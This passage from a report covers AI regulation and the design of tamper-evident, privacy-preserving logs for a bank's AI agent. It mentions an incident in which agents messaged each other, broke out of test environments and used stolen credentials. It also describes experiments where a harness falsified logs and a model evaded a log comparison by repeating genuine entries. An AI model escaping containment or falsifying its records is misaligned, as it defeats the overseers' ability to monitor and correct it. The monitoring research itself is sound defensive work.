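Other parts of the Act suggest that its duties can begin earlier. Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, explains that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These provisions show that lawmakers considered development, but the definition still contains the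 exclusion.

The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts nevertheless doubt that the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Under the official's reading, the Act would cover much of what the exemption otherwise leaves out, but only after a breakout. It would not require a developer to keep records of the weeks before one, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages.

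Some of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, it would be harder to argue that the incident fell entirely outside Article 55. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Regulators have not yet tested any of these readings. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, the Commission had found that the information the companies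 volunteered was insufficient. The Commission had not established a violation or imposed a penalty.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a more direct law that would make companies publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did, The Next Web reports. If such a law covered internal models, it would avoid the dispute over market placement. But the traces from this incident contained working credentials and stolen data, so companies would have to redact such material before publication, and someone independent would have to check the redactions.

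### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but some states regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. According to 虎嗅网, the law's computing-power threshold includes the computing used to retrain a model, and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) explicitly covers development.

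These laws therefore apply earlier in a model's life than the EU's definition appears to. But their main disclosure duties begin at deployment, and they supervise earlier work indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and annual third-party audits. An annual audit gives a developer a reason to document its safety measures, but does not by itself determine what an agent's log contains or how long the developer keeps it.

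The state laws concern model developers, so they would not specify what an American bank must record about its onboarding agent. The bank would have to consult banking, privacy and anti-discrimination law instead.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor appointed under it could not force a company to record its agents' actions or keep the logs until the audit.

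## Monitoring designs that protect records and keep them usable

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR lists the fields that an agent's log needs, so the bank has to design its own records. These records must hide clients' data from people who do not need it, while still letting the bank detect mistakes, stop the agent and explain its decisions later. Researchers have tested several parts of such a design, mostly one at a time and on artificial data, but other parts are based on judgement.

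### A recorder outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the record of its mistakes. The bank should therefore run the recorder on a separate machine that accepts new entries but blocks changes to existing ones, and should not give the agent the machine's password.

Few agents work this way. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had an AI model read the source code of 16 frameworks for building agents. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and a second model from another company also found none. Three of the frameworks have logs that accept only additions, but the harness still writes them.

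A harness can also accidentally leave gaps in its records. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and did not save the reply or the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete.

Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps because they kept a second log at two points that a harness cannot avoid. One recorder stored all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. In 84 of the runs, the only route out of the agent's network led through the first recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded. The bank could similarly use a gateway that carries every request to the credit bureau, the e-mail system and the account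 database.

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a weaker but cheaper arrangement. The software company records what the coding agent Cursor does on its developers' computers. A small script writes each tool call to a local file, and another program copies the file to a central server. On a Mac, a developer can change the file before it is copied, and so, presumably, can an agent that works under the developer's account. Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a computer stays active but stops sending events. This would reveal that someone had switched off the recorder, but not that someone had deleted one line from the file.

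The recorder should also put important details in separate fields. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) looked for one safety check in an artificial log. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just that one. Elastic had to restructure its log because the first version nested commands and file names three levels deep, which made them hard to search.

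### Tokens in place of names and passwords

Before the recorder stores an entry, it should replace names, account numbers and passwords with tokens. The same value must always produce the same token. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) uses the formula

t = prefix || H(S || v)

where v is the original value, S is a secret and || joins two pieces of text. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly turn back. The prefix shows what kind of value the token replaces, so "Maria Jensen" might become "client-7f3a" throughout the log. Without the secret, anyone with a list of the bank's clients could hash each name and look for a match.

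If each client's name is replaced with its own token throughout the log, reviewers can tell clients apart without learning their names. A reviewer could see that the agent asked the bureau about client-7f3a while working on an application from client-92c1. If a filter replaced both names with "[name removed]", the reviewer could not see that the agent had asked about the wrong client.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Where the Evidence Lives*. They built three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults in them, such as a filter that selected the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program received one version of the record and proposed a repair, which the researchers carried out. They also tried to identify the customer from the same version.

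| Version of the record | Correct output afterwards (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer's identity exposed (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 210 | 240 |
| Redaction by text pattern | 140 | 163 |
| Removal of sensitive fields | 140 | 226 |
| Metadata only, such as counts and settings | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Consistent tokens | 210 | 0 |

Twenty of the faulty runs produced the correct output without a repair. Redaction did badly on both measures. It removed the evidence of whose records the workflow had processed, but often missed the customer's e-mail address when it was encoded in a notification.

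With comparison facts, the recorder makes the comparison and stores only the result, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". A second, independently written program succeeded in all 42 of its faulty runs with tokens, in 39 with comparison facts and in 28 with either kind of redaction. Tokens let an investigator make comparisons that the recorder's designer did not foresee. Comparison facts suit live messages because they could fix the masked approval request discussed earlier. An employee who reads "Send passport copy. Recipient is the client: no" can refuse the request without seeing anyone's name.

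The zeros in the table apply only to the attacks that Xu and colleagues tried, which searched for identifiers in formats that the tokens covered. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version the researchers used. Removing seven counters from the comparison facts stopped this attack without reducing the first program's repair count. At the bank, a log entry showing that a client holds 14 company directorships might identify the client as surely as a name would.

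The bank must also decide how long a token stays the same. When Xu and colleagues used the same tokens in every run, an attacker could reliably link runs that involved the same customer and data. With new tokens for each run, the attacker did no better than chance in one workflow but still linked runs well in the other two. The bank could use new tokens for each application. If its fraud team had a reason to link two applications, it could ask the holder of the secret to do so.

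Replacing personal details with simple placeholders does not always destroy evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for working out which agent in a group wrote which passage. Replacing names and e-mail addresses with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy, because identifying the author did not depend on those details.

The recorder should create the tokens as it writes each entry, because if the bank cleaned its logs later, the original data would already have passed through other servers. Goutam, Kippen and colleagues (2026), in *Proteus*, built a system for Android devices that replaces personal data with tokens at the moment of logging and then encrypts the tokens with keys that change daily. It added a median of 0.2 milliseconds per message on real devices and 2.41% to the storage needed for a collection of 30.3 million log entries. These figures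 suggest that the method would be practical for the bank, though personal data appears in less predictable places in an agent's free text than in a device log. Goutam and colleagues assume that the software finds most of the personal data, and any name it misses stays in the log in plain text.

Passwords should also be replaced with tokens in the log. The Hugging Face investigation showed that a stolen credential can connect two companies' records. A token would let the bank see that an agent used the same password in two places, without letting anyone who reads the log use the password. But another company with a different secret would get a different token for the same password, so the two companies would need the originals or a shared secret to compare records.

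### Separate keys and separate views

The bank sometimes needs the originals, for instance to contact a client or examine a forged document. It should encrypt them, store them separately from the tokenised log, and give the keys to a team that doesn't run the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in steps. A master secret produces a key for each batch of events, and the batch key produces a key for each event:

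event key = F(batch key, event number)

Nobody can feasibly run the function F backwards, so an auditor who receives three keys to investigate three events out of a thousand cannot calculate the other keys. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can open the whole batch.

Chan and colleagues suggest controlling access to records along two scales. One is the amount of detail, from totals through records without names to fully identifiable records. The other is quantity, from all records, through approved searches, to specific records that someone requests for a stated reason. For the bank, this could lead to three views:

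- **Live supervisors** see the agent's current step, comparison facts and alerts. When a decision depends on a name, they see that name too.
- **Investigators** see whole runs with tokens. They can request the originals of the runs they are examining.
- **Outside auditors** see the tokenised log and the evidence that nobody has altered it. They choose a sample of runs themselves and receive the keys for those runs, because a sample chosen by the bank could leave out the worst ones.

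Elastic has a simpler version of this. Its general security staff can search the company's other logs, but only a small team can read the fields about coding agents. It also records commands and file names but not prompts or file contents. Before the rollout it published an internal page describing what it collects and who can read it, and it reports no objection to the principle. However, each entry also keeps Cursor's original message, so any field Cursor adds will enter the log before anyone has decided whether to record it.

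The person whose account the agent changed may also need a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that several systems kept detailed technical traces but no comparable record for the people affected. A bank could give a rejected client the reasons and the sources the agent used without showing them its log.

Each time someone opens an original, the bank should record who opened it, which record it was and why they opened it. Another team should hold this list. Otherwise, a log administrator could look up a neighbour's credit file and delete the evidence. Someone also has to check at least a random selection of entries each month.

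Strict access rules can slow an urgent response. If an employee has to wait four hours for permission to see who will receive a payment, the information comes too late to prevent any harm that happens sooner. Chan and colleagues propose that people show a compelling need, or get a third party's approval, before they see identifiable records. Emergency access postpones the approval until after the employee has seen the records. Once the employee enters a reason, the system opens the records of that one application for an hour and immediately notifies a reviewer, who decides the next working day whether the access was justified.

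This arrangement works only if someone carries out the later review. Otherwise, people can use emergency access routinely by filling in an extra form. Frequent use of emergency access may also mean that the normal procedure is too slow.

### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

A hash function can also show that someone has changed a log. The recorder calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

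hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a simpler one that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits, starting from h₀ = 7. Suppose the log contains three applicants' credit scores, and someone later changes the second from 430 to 730 to hide a bad decision.

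| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 712 | 929 | 712 | 929 |
| 2 | 430 | 229 | 730 | 529 |
| 3 | 655 | 754 | 655 | 054 |

If the editor changes only the score, it no longer matches the stored hash of 229. If the editor also recalculates the second and third hashes, the log is consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But if the bank's auditor had already received the last hash, 754, the new value of 054 would expose the edit. A forger could easily find other scores that lead to 754 with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

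The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates, uses a related structure across the internet.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten places in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed them everywhere except at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Grouping the events into batches and storing a combined hash for each batch exposed changes there too. But the system could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log only when someone kept a hash outside the log.

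Where the bank keeps the latest hash therefore matters more than the chain itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a tamper-evident log still requires people to trust the operator if the operator controls it. The bank could send the hash to its auditor or to a time-stamping service every hour. Anyone who rewrote the log could then change less than an hour of entries without being detected. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, suggests sending the hash out after every privileged action where the risk is high.

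The hash chain adds little computing time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. For the bank's 20,000 tool calls a day, that would be about one second of computing and 10 megabytes, though the credit files themselves would take up far more. Publishing one hash for every hundred events on a blockchain would cost the bank about $170 a year on a secondary network and about $500,000 on the main Ethereum network, at the fees the researchers assumed. They consider this useful mainly in disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they think it is enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

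Operators may have to delete personal data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) calculates the chain from a hash of the content, so the operator can later erase the encrypted content and the chain still verifies. A plain hash doesn't sufficiently protect short values such as credit scores. There are fewer than a thousand possible scores, so anyone could hash them all and find the one the bank had deleted. The recorder should add a random value to each score before hashing it, and the bank should delete that value together with the score.

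### What the chain misses and a second log can reveal

A hash chain protects only what the recorder wrote. If the agent queries the bureau about a fourth person and the harness never records it, the three existing entries still pass verification. If the harness initially records the false score of 730, the chain protects it just as it would the true score.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated both problems with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain and then made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

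Their second log exposed all 28. A program checked the outside log against the harness's record to find missing entries, and checked the record against the outside log to find invented or changed ones. In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison in advance and made one alteration in each of 66 records. The program found 64. In 84 unaltered records, it reported only real gaps left by SWE-agent. People and AI models who read such records without a second log did much worse. In another set of records, one AI model noticed 49% of the alterations, and a majority of human readers noticed 37%.

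The comparison needs careful preparation for each kind of log. In a further set, the program found 109 of 115 alterations. But with the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, it would also have flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Longer lists of exceptions reduced these false alarms to one, though the researchers wrote part of those lists after seeing the records. The second log needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the researchers' version, which kept a copy every time a harness rewrote its file.

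The bank can make the same comparison with the credit bureau's log. If the agent's log shows three queries and the bureau's shows four, the bank has found an omission, although it still has to find out who sent the fourth query. If the agent's log shows a score of 730 and the bureau's shows 430, the bank has found a false entry. A log of the model's traffic might not reveal this, because the harness could have given the model the same false score. Dai and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the harness gave the model a false report that a failed software test had passed. The model's traffic contained the false report, but the record of which programs had run and how they had ended exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred.

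The bank should match each of the bureau's entries to only one entry in the agent's log. Otherwise, the log could list the same credit check twice and pass. When Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to invent entries that would escape the comparison, it succeeded by repeating genuine ones. Matching each outside entry only once stopped this, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records in one format.

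The two companies can compare most entries without exchanging clients' names. Comparing a shared request number, the time and the result code would reveal missing queries. To check scores or identities, they could compare tokens made with a shared secret.

The model developer's records can provide another check on a log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the developer's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. A bank with a zero-retention agreement would lose this check because the developer would have no copies.

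Approvals also need an independent record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's log shows a click on "confirm" for one e-mail, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this one e-mail disproves the firm's claim. Elsewhere in the example, a signed and verified agent log lists three e-mails, while the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The firm cannot tell from these records whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

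Zhao and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, an agent's own log cannot establish that the agent always followed a rule, because the agent could have broken the rule once, left this out, and produced the same log. They therefore suggest that standards bodies ask the operators of each deployment to name a second writer, such as a mail gateway, for every important kind of action. Some events have no second writer. For example, no outside company can confirm that an agent compared a passport photo with a client's face, so a bank has to keep the photo and repeat the comparison for a sample of cases.

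### What should happen when logging fails

Before running a command, Cursor waits for a response from Elastic's script. The script approves the action before writing the record, so a full disk or a fault in the script can at worst leave a line missing from the log, without holding up the developer. If the script crashes without responding, Cursor still lets the action proceed unless an administrator has set the "failClosed" option.

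Elastic had good reasons for this choice. It wanted to see what agents were doing without disrupting anyone's work, and it expected developers to remove a tool that slowed them down. The script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 computers in about two months, and a stricter version might have collected far less. A logging system that can halt every agent also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the whole company's work.

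But faults can then go unnoticed. Elastic found that Cursor never ran the script if the script's file path contained a space, and gave no warning. Cursor also read its new settings only after a restart, so the installation looked successful on every computer while no data arrived. If an attacker disabled the script, the agent would also keep running without a record.

*CAGE-1* (2026) recommends the opposite for business agents. If the audit evidence is incomplete, the agent should stop, ask a person or limit itself to a safer action. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) argues that robots need a stricter rule than websites. After any failure, the system should return the robot to the last logged state and record that it did so. A half-updated website can still serve visitors while engineers decide what to do, but a robot with a half-installed grasping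 program may move its arm dangerously.

The bank can apply a different rule to each kind of action when logging fails. During an hour-long failure, halting everything would hold up about 830 tool calls. Halting only irreversible actions would hold up about seven, assuming they make up 0.8% of calls, as Anthropic estimated for its own customers. The agent could keep reading documents and store the log entries on its machine until logging resumed, but it should wait to open accounts or send money.

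The recorder should store one entry before each of these actions and another after it. If a crash occurs between the two entries, staff can use the first to identify which payment to check. The bank can also freeze any new account that has no log entry, much as the robot returns to its last recorded state, but it cannot freeze money that has already left.

Both designs need an alarm for missing entries. The bank could send a harmless test action through the agent's tools every few minutes and alert staff if the action does not appear in the log.

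### Summaries that leave out individuals

Managers may need to know what the agent does across thousands of applications without reading any of them. Anthropic built a system called Clio for a similar purpose. *Clio* (2024) describes how an AI model summarises each conversation in at most two sentences. The model is told to leave out phone numbers, e-mail addresses and all proper nouns, including names and places. The system then works with the summaries instead of the conversations. At the bank, such a system might report that 40 applications this week stalled over foreign address documents.

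A model told to leave out names may still miss some. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests how well models recognise names when given Clio's own instructions, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests whether private details leak into summaries of whole groups of conversations. Other automatic tools have high error rates. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Presidio, a common program for detecting personal data, left the customer's identity exposed in 235 of 240 runs with its default settings. The bank could plant invented client names in some transcripts and check whether they appear in the summaries.

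*Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which in its usual definition guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Urania produced about 4,000 summaries in this way and sorted them into about 70 topics.

The same guarantee limits what a supervisor can detect. Suppose ε is 1 and the bank raises an alert when a daily summary looks unusual. If alerts occur on 5% of days without a particular faulty run, they can occur on at most 5% × e, or about 14%, of days with it. The summary hides one bad application for the same reason that it hides one client. Summaries can reveal a problem that affects hundreds of clients, but they cannot replace a monitor that checks each run. A model also still has to process every transcript to produce them.

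### How long to keep each record

The bank should keep records of serious events longer than routine ones. It could keep records of routine runs for six months, or for as long as the law requires if that is longer. It could keep records of runs that raised an alert for two years, and everything related to an incident until the investigation and any legal case have ended.

This rule is weak because the bank assigns severity using its monitors, and a failure they miss looks like a routine run. The bank can compensate by keeping a random 1% of routine runs for longer. With 1,000 applications a day, that would be 3,650 runs a year. If an undiscovered fault affected one application in a thousand, a year's sample would have a 97% chance of containing at least one example. The bank would have to justify keeping this personal data, and could store it with tokens and delete the originals.

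An investigator should be able to suspend deletion immediately, before anyone knows how serious an event is. Otherwise, automatic deletion could destroy evidence while managers discuss whether to call the event an incident.

### The finished design for the bank

The evidence for the parts of this design varies in strength.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record outside the harness and compare the two logs | Experiments with five coding harnesses, on tasks of up to seven minutes |
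| Replace names with consistent tokens | Experiments with artificial customer data; cost measured on Android devices |
| Chain the entries and keep the latest hash elsewhere | Experiments with artificial logs; speed also measured on five real coding runs |
| Compare the agent's log with the bureau's | Judgement, supported by the experiments with coding harnesses |
| Continue routine work when logging fails | Elastic's experience, without a comparison with a stricter rule |
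| Halt irreversible actions when logging fails | Judgement |
| Give supervisors, investigators and auditors different views | Judgement |
| Allow emergency access and review it afterwards | Judgement |
| Set retention by severity | Judgement, within legal limits |

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records because it varies between models, it may reveal trade secrets, and contracts may forbid logging it. The bank should still keep an encrypted copy of any reasoning it receives, because investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion learned the agents' motive only from their reasoning and messages.

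The table applies the design to the bank's agent. The retention periods are for routine runs, and a longer legal period takes precedence.

| Event | Live view | Stored record | Who may read it | Retention | Task lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a client's document | Document type and source | Token, source and hash; encrypted original | Investigators; auditors for sampled runs | 6 months | Finding a planted instruction afterwards |
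| Agent queries the credit bureau | "Query matches applicant: yes" or "no" | Client token, request number, time and result; encrypted credit file | Supervisors see the match; investigators see the rest | 6 months | Detecting a query about the wrong person |
| Agent recommends a decision | Decision and main reason | Decision, rules in force and encrypted reasoning | Investigators; auditors for sampled runs | 6 months | Explaining why the bank rejected a client |
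| Employee approves an action | Full details, including the client's name | Approver, exact action and time, written by the permission server | Supervisors, investigators and auditors | 6 months | Establishing who authorised the action |
| Agent opens an account | "Waiting for log", then "opened" | One entry before and one after, compared daily with the account database | Supervisors, investigators and auditors | 6 months | Stopping an unrecorded account opening |
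| Agent reports progress | Completed steps and time since the last one | Changes of status only | Supervisors and investigators | 30 days | Noticing a stuck agent in time |
| Employee stops the agent | Confirmation and list of calls in progress | Who stopped it, when, and which calls still took effect | Supervisors, investigators and auditors | 2 years | Checking that the stop worked |
| Someone opens an original | Immediate notice to a reviewer if it is an emergency | Reader, reason and records opened, held by another team | Reviewers and auditors | 2 years | Detecting misuse of clients' data |
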